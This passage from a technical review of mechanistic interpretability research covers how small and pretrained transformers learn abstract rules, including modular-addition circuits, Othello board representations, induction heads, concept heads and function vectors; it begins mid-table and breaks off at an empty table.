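| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: near 100% |
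| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Words tied to one role in training | all words: near 0% | no words: 98% |

The result for 200 puzzles is the least informative, because those networks failed on new puzzles and contained no general solution to find. In the other experiments, even the networks with low flip rates solved new puzzles.

When every word had a fixed role, those networks could associate words with roles. The small-vocabulary case is less clear. Li and Webb attribute it to a solution based on first-order statistics, but in these puzzles a word's identity carries no information about the rule. The networks may instead have used a separate check for each vocabulary word, such as whether the first and third words were both "cat". A hundred such checks would solve every puzzle without producing any state that different words share. With 10,000 words,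 one general comparison would be much simpler than separate checks. This is speculative, but it would explain why a larger vocabulary helps.

The 5% for 100 words is hard to reconcile with the 98% for words with no fixed role, since Li and Webb's training curves for the tied-word experiment also come from networks with 100 words. They don't comment on the difference. Timing may explain it, because at this vocabulary size the flip rate keeps changing long after accuracy has levelled off.

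With 50 or 100 words, the flip rate eventually rose sharply with further training. For the standard 12-layer network with 50 words, the rise came about 6.5 times later in training than high accuracy did. A two-layer network with less than 1% of the parameters skipped the early phase, and its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy converged. This fits the last section's argument about capacity, since a network with spare capacity can use an inefficient solution. Because the flip rate can rise long after accuracy does, a test of whether a type of network "learns rules" can give opposite results depending on when training stops.

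Networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed when words that had each kept one role in training swapped roles, but networks with much larger vocabularies passed the same test. The larger-vocabulary networks could have memorized each word's role, but that would have required thousands of separate associations, and they learned the rule instead.

None of this depended much on the architecture. Li and Webb tested three variants of the transformer. One gave each position its own MLP weights, one used a single matrix for queries, keys and values, and one replaced the dot product in attention with a small network. Flip rates stayed at 100% in the first two and fell to about 90% in the third. They also trained an MLP network with no attention, which received all the words of the puzzle at once. It reached 100% in all five runs and depended on vocabulary size and fixed roles in much the same way, though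 it needed about twice as many training steps. So this task doesn't require attention. But the puzzles are short and always have the same layout, so an MLP network can use particular weights to compare the third word with the first. That wouldn't work for ordinary text, where the relevant words can be anywhere.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known late change in a small network's behavior is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but handles new ones only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how such a network works. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two, but the network's task used the equivalent of a 113-hour clock. The network trained on 30% of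 the 12,769 possible sums and began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network's embeddings place each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle about $k$ times. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the network does with a standard identity and a matching one for the sine:

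$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\,\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\,\sin\theta_b$$

Finally, it gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, with some weight $\alpha_k$ for each circle:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 on this clock. On the circle with frequency 14, 60 is at 156° and 70 is at 242°. The identity gives (−0.91)(−0.47) − (0.41)(−0.88) = 0.79, which is the cosine of 38°, and 17 is at 38°. So 17 gets the maximum score of 1 from this circle, but 25 gets 0.998, because the eight steps from 17 to 25 make almost exactly one full turn at frequency 14. The other circles separate the two. At frequency 35, for instance, 25 gets −0.99. If all five circles have equal weight, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores 1.4. The next-highest score after 17's is 2.6, for 1 and 33.

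Ablations confirmed that the network relies on this method. It computes its answer from ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that removing these directions made the network do worse than uniform guessing, and that removing everything else from the MLP activations halved its loss. The values along the ten directions are approximately the same for 60 + 70, 100 + 30 and 8 + 9, and the output depends on them, so they fit the definition of an abstraction very well.

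Nanda and colleagues also tracked the method during training. It started to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, just before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks, trained without weight decay, instead solved new puzzles before they developed the common state.

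Later work has revised the details. Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use a second method, which they called Pizza to distinguish it from the original Clock. In Pizza, attention merely adds the two embeddings. The result still depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

$$\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

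Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of learned circuits in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and concluded that the supposed Clock networks do the same, so the pure Clock does not arise in practice. If this is right, 60 + 70 and 8 + 9 are still represented differently when they enter the MLP layer's neurons, and the MLP layer produces most of the invariance.

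McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the variants have in common. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, much as frequency 14 leaves 9, 17 and 25, and only one candidate appears in every set. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both transformers and MLP networks. The circles themselves are not in dispute, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found them.

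Even a correct algorithm may not fully describe a network's behaviour. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) continuously varied the inputs to the network that Nanda and colleagues had studied, including values that correspond to no number. If the network multiplied exactly as the algorithm describes, a tiny circle of inputs would come out as a tiny circle. Instead, the MLP layer typically turned it into an ellipse about twice as long as it was wide. The network still gets all 12,769 sums right, so the algorithm describes it well on inputs that correspond to numbers, but only loosely between them.

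### A board reconstructed from moves

In modular addition, the network receives both numbers directly. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, in a setup where the input never shows the arrangement of discs on the board. Players place discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain its accuracy.

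Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty got more than 20% of squares wrong and did little better than on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. To test whether the network uses this information, they altered its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then counted the predicted moves that were illegal on the altered board and the legal moves that were missing. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

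Nonlinear probes had been needed because of the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6% accurate at the best layer, while a linear probe for colours reached only 75%. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two, for the same reason that a single matrix failed on Anna and Ben in the last section. With the right labels, adding one vector per layer changed the network's representation of the board, with 0.10 errors on average. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

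According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the accepted account is that the network first updates its internal board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. Simpler cues may be enough by then, since a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions as expected in these late positions, so the network apparently uses the board alongside other methods.

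*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that the Othello experiments changed the last position at several layers in turn, whereas a clean test would change the state at one depth and leave the rest of the computation alone. Li and Webb's flip rate has the same weakness. The Othello result is still consistent with a board that the layers build gradually and use as they go.

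*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with larger and more varied models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence of an internal board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained each network on multiple games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's internal board in another, in at least one case about as accurately as that game's own probe. The network therefore seems to use the same internal state for both games, which couldn't be shown by training a separate network on each.

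### Accurate predictions without the expected law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's internal board helps it with new tasks. They further trained copies of the network on many small datasets in which the output depended only on the board. If the network builds on its internal board, two lists of moves that lead to the same position should get the same output, and lists that lead to different positions should usually get different outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. The same architecture without training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

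By this measure, learning the game didn't help at all, which is surprising given how accurately probes can read the board. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves, and the original training rewarded only moves. Another possible reason is that the residual stream contains more than the board, so further training on a small dataset could pick up other details instead. For example, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Li and colleagues showed that the network uses the board to predict moves, but it won't necessarily use the board for a new task.

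In their other main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. For one set of solar systems, the best fit instead made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the masses. Four other sets each gave a different, equally strange formula. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

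The experiment is strong evidence that this network had no readily usable representation of force. It is weaker evidence that the network applied five different laws, because a search for a formula returns one even when the predictions follow no law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues, who cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, had set up the task. The network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. The best linear prediction of position from the token embeddings had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Because the network couldn't recover distances reliably, it could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

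Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which kept small errors from building up. With these changes, a network given a long history of positions fitted a Keplerian ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, while one given only the most recent positions developed representations of Newtonian force. An ellipse is also a compact description that holds for many orbits, so a network without Newton's law may still have an abstraction other than the one the researchers were testing for.

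In a simplified version of the planet task, Liu and colleagues found that smaller vocabularies gave much better maps of space, which also complicates Li and Webb's finding about vocabulary. The results probably differ because the words in Li and Webb's puzzles are interchangeable, so adding more of them only makes word-by-word solutions more demanding. Each spatial token has a particular place among the others, and the network needs enough data to learn it.

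### How training aligns concept directions

These experiments show when a common state appears but not why training produces one. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, answer this exactly for a simple case with two concepts, shape and colour. They average a network's activations for each of the four combinations and compute the direction from circle to square twice, once for red objects and once for blue ones:

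$$u_{\text{red}} = \mu_{\text{red square}} - \mu_{\text{red circle}}, \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = \mu_{\text{blue square}} - \mu_{\text{blue circle}}$$

Their measure is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, changing the shape moves the activation in the same direction whatever the colour, and a shape probe trained on red objects also works on blue ones. Yang, Saxe and Latham call $\alpha$ "abstraction", but "alignment" is a better name for it here because it measures how invariant the direction is, not whether the model uses it.

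Alignment suffers when part of the activation depends on the particular combination, for instance a component that is high for red squares and blue circles and low for the other two. Let $\nu$ be the strength of such components relative to the strength of shape, both in the inputs and in the targets the network learns to produce. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, the main theorem gives the alignment at the end of training:

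$$\alpha_{\text{final}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_{\text{in}}\,\nu_{\text{target}}}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_{\text{in}}\,\nu_{\text{target}}}}$$

The final alignment depends only on the structure of the inputs and targets, and it is perfect if either is free of combination effects. If the inputs have no alignment ($\nu_{\text{in}} = 1$) and the targets have an alignment of 0.92 ($\nu_{\text{target}} = 0.04$), the network ends up with an alignment of 0.67. A version of the theorem for deeper networks gives 0.88 for six hidden layers, because extra layers bring the result closer to the targets' alignment.

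The starting weights affect how alignment changes during training but not its final value. If they are very small, alignment can rise almost to 1 and stay there for a long time before it declines. A network whose training stops in that period would look more abstract than the theorem predicts for the end of training. Yang, Saxe and Latham trained small image networks on pictures of coloured shapes, and these followed the predicted trends for depth and starting weights, though not the exact formula.

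How much of this applies to language models is uncertain. The exact solution assumes, among other things, that the output weights are always optimal. The theory does explain why we should not expect perfect alignment by default, since the next token in a text is partly random and therefore a noisy target.

Another theorem covers very wide networks with either of two nonlinear functions, one of them a generalisation of ReLU. With either function, alignment is never stronger after it than before, and is usually weaker. Yang, Saxe and Latham tested this on two pretrained transformers, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 E2B. In the MLP layer just before the activations they measured, they replaced GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with a function that leaves its input unchanged, and ran the model again.

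For Gemma, the 18 concepts were translations between pairs of languages, each based on 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Alignment rose for all of them, and probes generalised at least as well as before for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. In DINOv3, the alignment of shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. The direction of the effect matches the theory, which is encouraging because the theorem doesn't cover GELU or deep networks. But the altered model no longer performs its original computation, so the test provides a way to find a cleaner direction without establishing whether the model uses it.

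### From small models to large ones

Small and large models work differently even on nearly the same puzzles. Li and Webb's small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, the early heads that pretrained models appear to use to assign roles to words. Pretrained models then apply the rule with two other kinds of heads, but the small networks rotated subspaces instead. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules would produce the missing heads, but they haven't tested this. A mechanism found in a small model is therefore at most a good hypothesis about a large one.

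Each of these networks was also trained on one narrow kind of task for long enough to master it, while a language model learns a huge number of regularities at once, many from few examples. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task with a single circuit, and that larger models have more and bigger circuits. Size alone can change the result. For example, Li and Webb's two-layer network skipped the phase that the 12-layer network went through.

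The diversity results also don't clearly predict what happens in language models. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, far above the 500 at which flip rates approached 100%. But real words are also strongly tied to roles. For example, "the" is almost never a verb, and "Paris" is usually a place. In Li and Webb's experiments, the effect of a large vocabulary outweighed that of fixed roles, but those networks had only two rules to learn, and either rule applied equally well to every word.

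## What attention heads do in pretrained models

The training text of a large language model doesn't follow a single rule, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. Attention heads are a good place to start because each has two maps that can store different things. The query-key map can store a relation to look for, while the value-output map can store what information to write about the position the head finds.

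Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe heads in GPT-2 Small with rules such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". At "speaks", a head following this rule attends to any earlier Canadian city, and what it extracts there makes "English" more likely. Let $q$ be the feature direction for "speaks", $k$ the one for Canadian cities, and $u$ the direction in the head's output that promotes "English". The rule then needs two positive numbers:

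$$(W_Q q)\cdot(W_K k) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u\cdot(W_V k) > 0$$

A head can store exceptions in the same way. "Montreal" may match the query better than other cities but have a negative value score. Since attention weights add up to 1, "Montreal" also takes weight away from the other cities. Friedman and colleagues found signs of such exceptions in over a quarter of features as early as the first layer. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers.

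Such a rule involves an abstraction if $k$ is a single direction that stands for all Canadian cities. A head with a separate rule for each city, such as Toronto or Vancouver, would produce the same output without the abstraction.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, read the value-output map directly from the weights, without running the model. For every pair of tokens $s$ and $t$ they compute

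$$M_{s,t} = u_t\cdot (W_O W_V\, e_s)$$

where $e_s$ is the embedding of $s$, and $u_t$ is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score $t$. A high value means that the head promotes $t$ when it reads $s$. To test for the country-to-capital relation, they count how often the capital is among the top 10 tokens in its country's row, or the top 25 for Llama 3.1 models. A head counts as implementing the relation if it passes for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold they chose after looking at randomly initialised heads.

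These scores largely agreed with what the heads of Llama 3.1 8B wrote when the model ran. The correlation was 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for a word's last letter when the heads could also read the surrounding text. In one of the six models, removing the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero without lowering accuracy on control tasks. Removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. But removing the heads for comparatives ("big" to "bigger") also cut accuracy on the control tasks, from 92% to 63%.

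A head that maps France to Paris and Egypt to Cairo may just be the associative memory described earlier, storing one arbitrary pair per country. Whatever identifies the question as being about capitals is a more promising candidate for an abstraction.

### Attention in fact recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier words, using about 1,200 sentences per model that the model had completed correctly. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the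 relation, "is owned by", therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

By then, the state at the subject's last token contains much more information about the subject than its name. Geva and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to this state and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers of GPT-2, nearly half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the early MLP layers' updates at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

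Attention then seems to select the right attribute. In GPT-2, the update from at least one attention layer to the last position had the final answer as its top token for 68% of the sentences, compared with 31% for MLP layers. The answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's own state, so the heads weren't just passing on the subject's most prominent attribute. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked the subject's name to the answer, and a few frequently used heads held hundreds of such links. The true share could be higher, because this check used plain word embeddings, whereas the heads take the enriched state as input.

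The roles of attention and MLP layers in factual recall vary between models. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in GPT-2 Small that move the country's name to the last position, and finds that only part of the mapping from country to capital happens inside a head. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token.

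*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that some heads extract attributes of the subject whatever the question, including irrelevant ones, so the relation does not select the attribute in these heads. Other heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as many different sports after "plays the sport of". The right answer scores highest because both kinds of head promote it. Adding separate support from the subject and the relation cannot work for every fact, because it can lead to ties like the one between Rome and Oslo in the earlier example of Anna and Ben. Such cases need a mechanism that combines the two, and the paper also reports mixed heads that attend to both.

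### Induction heads

The heads discussed so far use facts from training. An induction head uses only the prompt. Suppose a text contains "Priya Okafor sat down" and later "Then Priya", with each name a single token. Two heads in different layers can predict "Okafor":

1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Okafor" attends to the token just before it and writes "the previous token was Priya" into the residual stream there.
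2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Priya" matches its own token against these notes. It finds the one at "Okafor", attends to that position and copies the word there, which raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in attention-only transformers with two layers. It cannot form in one layer, because the second step uses the first step's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make the attended token more likely to be predicted next.

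The circuit works for any pair of tokens, so it implements a general rule rather than a table of common word pairs. But its outputs need not have anything in common across inputs. After "Priya" it writes "Okafor", and after another name it writes a different surname. Because the rule is in the weights and the activations carry particular words, a model can follow a general rule without an internal state that represents that rule.

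Olsson and colleagues also observed that some of these heads did more than literal copying. They proposed a "fuzzy" version, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one:

$$[A^*][B^*]\;\ldots\;[A] \rightarrow [B], \qquad A^*\approx A,\; B^*\approx B$$

An induction head could continue a French sentence from its English counterpart if words such as "cat" and "chat" have similar internal states. Any abstraction here is in the states that the head compares. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads account for most of what models learn from their prompts. They rated their evidence as strong and causal only for small attention-only models, and as correlational for large models.

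### Copying words and copying meanings

A head that copies single tokens works poorly for translation, because a word may have two tokens in one language and four in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names instead. They tested four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

Their search used multi-token words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contained a random sequence, then "waxwing", then the same random sequence again. The researchers saved each head's output at the point where "w" should come next, and patched it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens. They then measured how this changed the probability of "ax", the token after "w". If a head's output raises the probability of a token beyond the next one, the head is probably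 carrying the whole word. As a control, they ran the same test with random tokens in place of the word. The largest effects were at least three times smaller, so the heads do not simply copy several tokens at a time.

A similar test, using random tokens and the next token, identified ordinary induction heads, or token heads. Their ranking overlapped little with that of the concept heads. The two kinds of head also attended to different parts of the next word. In "windowpane", for example, token heads attended to the beginning and concept heads to the end, where earlier studies had found information about whole words.

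In the ablation tests, the prompt contained a list of ten words and the start of a matching list, such as the words' English translations. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect nonsense copying. Ablating the token heads ruined nonsense copying and left translation intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads can copy them. The separation between the two sets was less clear in Pythia 6.9B and weaker for single-token words.

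With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, changing "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines". After the same kind of ablation, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The best evidence that these heads carry meanings comes from patching between translation prompts. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama 2 7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. They patched them into a prompt asking for the Chinese translation of a different Japanese word. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The patched state therefore determined the meaning, while the other prompt still determined the language. This satisfies both halves of the definition of an abstraction, at least for translated words, since later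 layers use the state and can express it in a language that neither the source prompt's question nor its answer was in. Eighty heads are about 8% of the model's total, however, so the result does not locate the meaning very precisely. (Multilingual features in other parts of the network provide separate evidence.)

Patching a different set of heads, those that form function vectors, had the opposite effect. When their outputs from a French–English prompt replaced those in a German–Russian prompt, the model still translated the second prompt's word, but into English instead of Russian. The model appears to use function vectors to determine the task rather than the content.

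### A rule in three steps

Ordinary induction cannot continue the pattern of roles in "cat dog cat", "oil pig oil", "sun map", because "map" has not occurred before. Yang and colleagues propose that Llama3-70B continues such patterns by turning the words into symbols, continuing the pattern of symbols, and turning the result back into a word. They attribute each step to a different kind of attention head.

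Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, are the role-finding heads described earlier. They write the same symbol, which stands for role A, at the second "cat" and the second "oil".

Symbolic induction heads operate in the middle layers, at the last position of the prompt. They attend to the third word in each of the two complete groups and copy the symbol for A, which is present at both. The last position then holds a prediction that the next word will have role A, but doesn't yet specify the word.

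In later layers, retrieval heads use this symbol to find the word that fills role A in the unfinished group ("sun") and copy that word. Yang and colleagues checked where each kind of head attends, and the attention patterns largely matched this account. The symbol abstraction heads had sharper patterns in the second example than in the first.

To find heads that carry roles, the researchers patched between pairs of prompts like these:

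| Prompt | First group | Second group | Unfinished group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | cat dog cat | oil pig oil | sun map | sun |
| Source of the patch (ABB) | dog cat cat | pig oil oil | map sun | sun |

The right answer is "sun" in both. A head that carries the answer as a word would therefore change nothing when its output is patched from one prompt to the other. A head that carries the role would bring over B, and in the original prompt the B word is "map". To find heads that carry words, the researchers kept the ABA rule in both prompts and only swapped the last two words, so that the second prompt ended in "map sun". The role is now A in both, and only a head that carries the literal answer can shift the prediction to "map". In each case the measure is how far the patch moves the model's raw score for "map" relative to "sun":

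$$s = \big[\ell_{\text{patched}}(\text{map})-\ell_{\text{patched}}(\text{sun})\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{original}}(\text{map})-\ell_{\text{original}}(\text{sun})\big]$$

Besides the early-layer effect already described, patching roles had an effect at the end of the prompt in middle layers, and patching words had an effect there in later layers. A fairly small number of heads was responsible in each of these places.

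Yang and colleagues then tested whether each kind of head represents roles or words by comparing the heads' outputs across four prompts made from the same words, in which each word appeared in both roles. The outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were similar mainly when the role was the same, and those of retrieval heads when the word was the same. The first two kinds of head still retained some information about the words, so their symbols are only approximately invariant. The ablation result described earlier held for each of the three kinds of head separately, which suggests that the model needs all three steps.

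This is unusually complete evidence for one task, covering where the heads attend, what their outputs have in common, what those outputs cause, and what happens without the heads. But because the groups have only three words, it is unclear whether the outputs represent a role or a fixed place to copy from. The patching scores also come from only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

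Across all heads, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores, but 0.82 with the scores that identify function vector heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. This is less certain because they computed both scores on ABA and ABB puzzles. The two causal tests pick out similar heads for that one task, but this doesn't establish that the same heads are used for other tasks, such as producing antonyms or translating.

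### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that encode which task a prompt demonstrates, across many kinds of task. For the antonym task, for example, a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small" and ends with a new word. They ran many such prompts for each task and averaged each head's output at the last token, writing the average as $\bar a^{\,t}$ for head $a$ and task $t$.

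Next they shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer show any task. While the model runs on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replace one head's output with its average from the good prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{effect}(a) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

They average this effect over tasks and prompts, choose the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects, and add up the averages of those heads for the task in question. The sum is the function vector:

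$$v_t = \sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

For GPT-J, they used 10 of its 448 heads. To test the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The results below are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
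| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only words the model gets right when given ten good examples. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream instead raised accuracy without examples to only 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters a lot. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text of the form "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% with it.

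A function vector is averaged over many prompts and then applied to new words, so it does not contain the answer. It has much less effect in late layers, which suggests that later components have to carry out the task it specifies. Function vectors therefore easily meet the causal half of the definition.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tended to work only if they came from the colon just before an answer. In Gemma 3 models, function vectors did not induce the tasks at all when the prompt had no examples. The choice of heads also isn't unique. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads without patching, by how far their output on task prompts departs from their average on ordinary text. *Shared Lexical Task Representations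 Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes another kind of task representation, which comes from a largely separate set of heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Induction heads and function vector heads are competing explanations of how a model learns a task from its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked all heads by induction score and by function vector score, using 26 tasks to find the function vector heads, and tested the effect of ablating heads on 19 other tasks.

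Ablating function vector heads did more damage than ablating induction heads in every model, and the gap grew with model size. Ablating induction heads also did more harm than ablating random heads, but this result was misleading because the top heads on either the induction or function vector score typically rank above 90–95% of all heads on the other, though few are in the top 2% on both. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test without ablating the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads then did about as little harm as ablating random heads.

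Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In all but the smallest models, this improvement depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads. Literal copying helps in long texts because names and phrases recur, but a prompt full of antonyms contains nothing to copy.

The same distinction probably explains an apparent counterexample. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models synthetic token sequences to predict. Ablating all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The tokens were arbitrary, so a model could learn their regularities only from the sequence itself. Ablating every induction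 head also removed any that would score highly as function vector heads.

The two mechanisms may still be related. In the Pythia models, which were saved at different stages of training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, and Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more abstract one, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming. This hypothesis also doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

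### Causing a task without representing the concept

If function vector heads are responsible for most learning from examples, it matters whether their outputs represent concepts. The poor invariance of function vectors, mentioned earlier, is a reason to doubt that they do. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this with seven concepts, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. The study used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, and tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

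Function vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90.

The researchers then selected heads whose outputs group by concept regardless of format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a table containing 1 for pairs with the same concept and 0 for all others. They added up the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations to get what they call a concept vector. The two kinds of vector come from heads in similar layers, but the heads are mostly different. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model.

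Opiełka and colleagues chose these heads for their invariance, so we would expect concept vectors to be more invariant. Steering is a more independent test. They wrote prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, such as English antonyms and English-to-French translation, and ended with a new word. When that word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without steering had a 49% probability of starting the French translation and only a 2% probability of answering "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each format. The table lists the token whose probability rose most, with the rise in percentage points.

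| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
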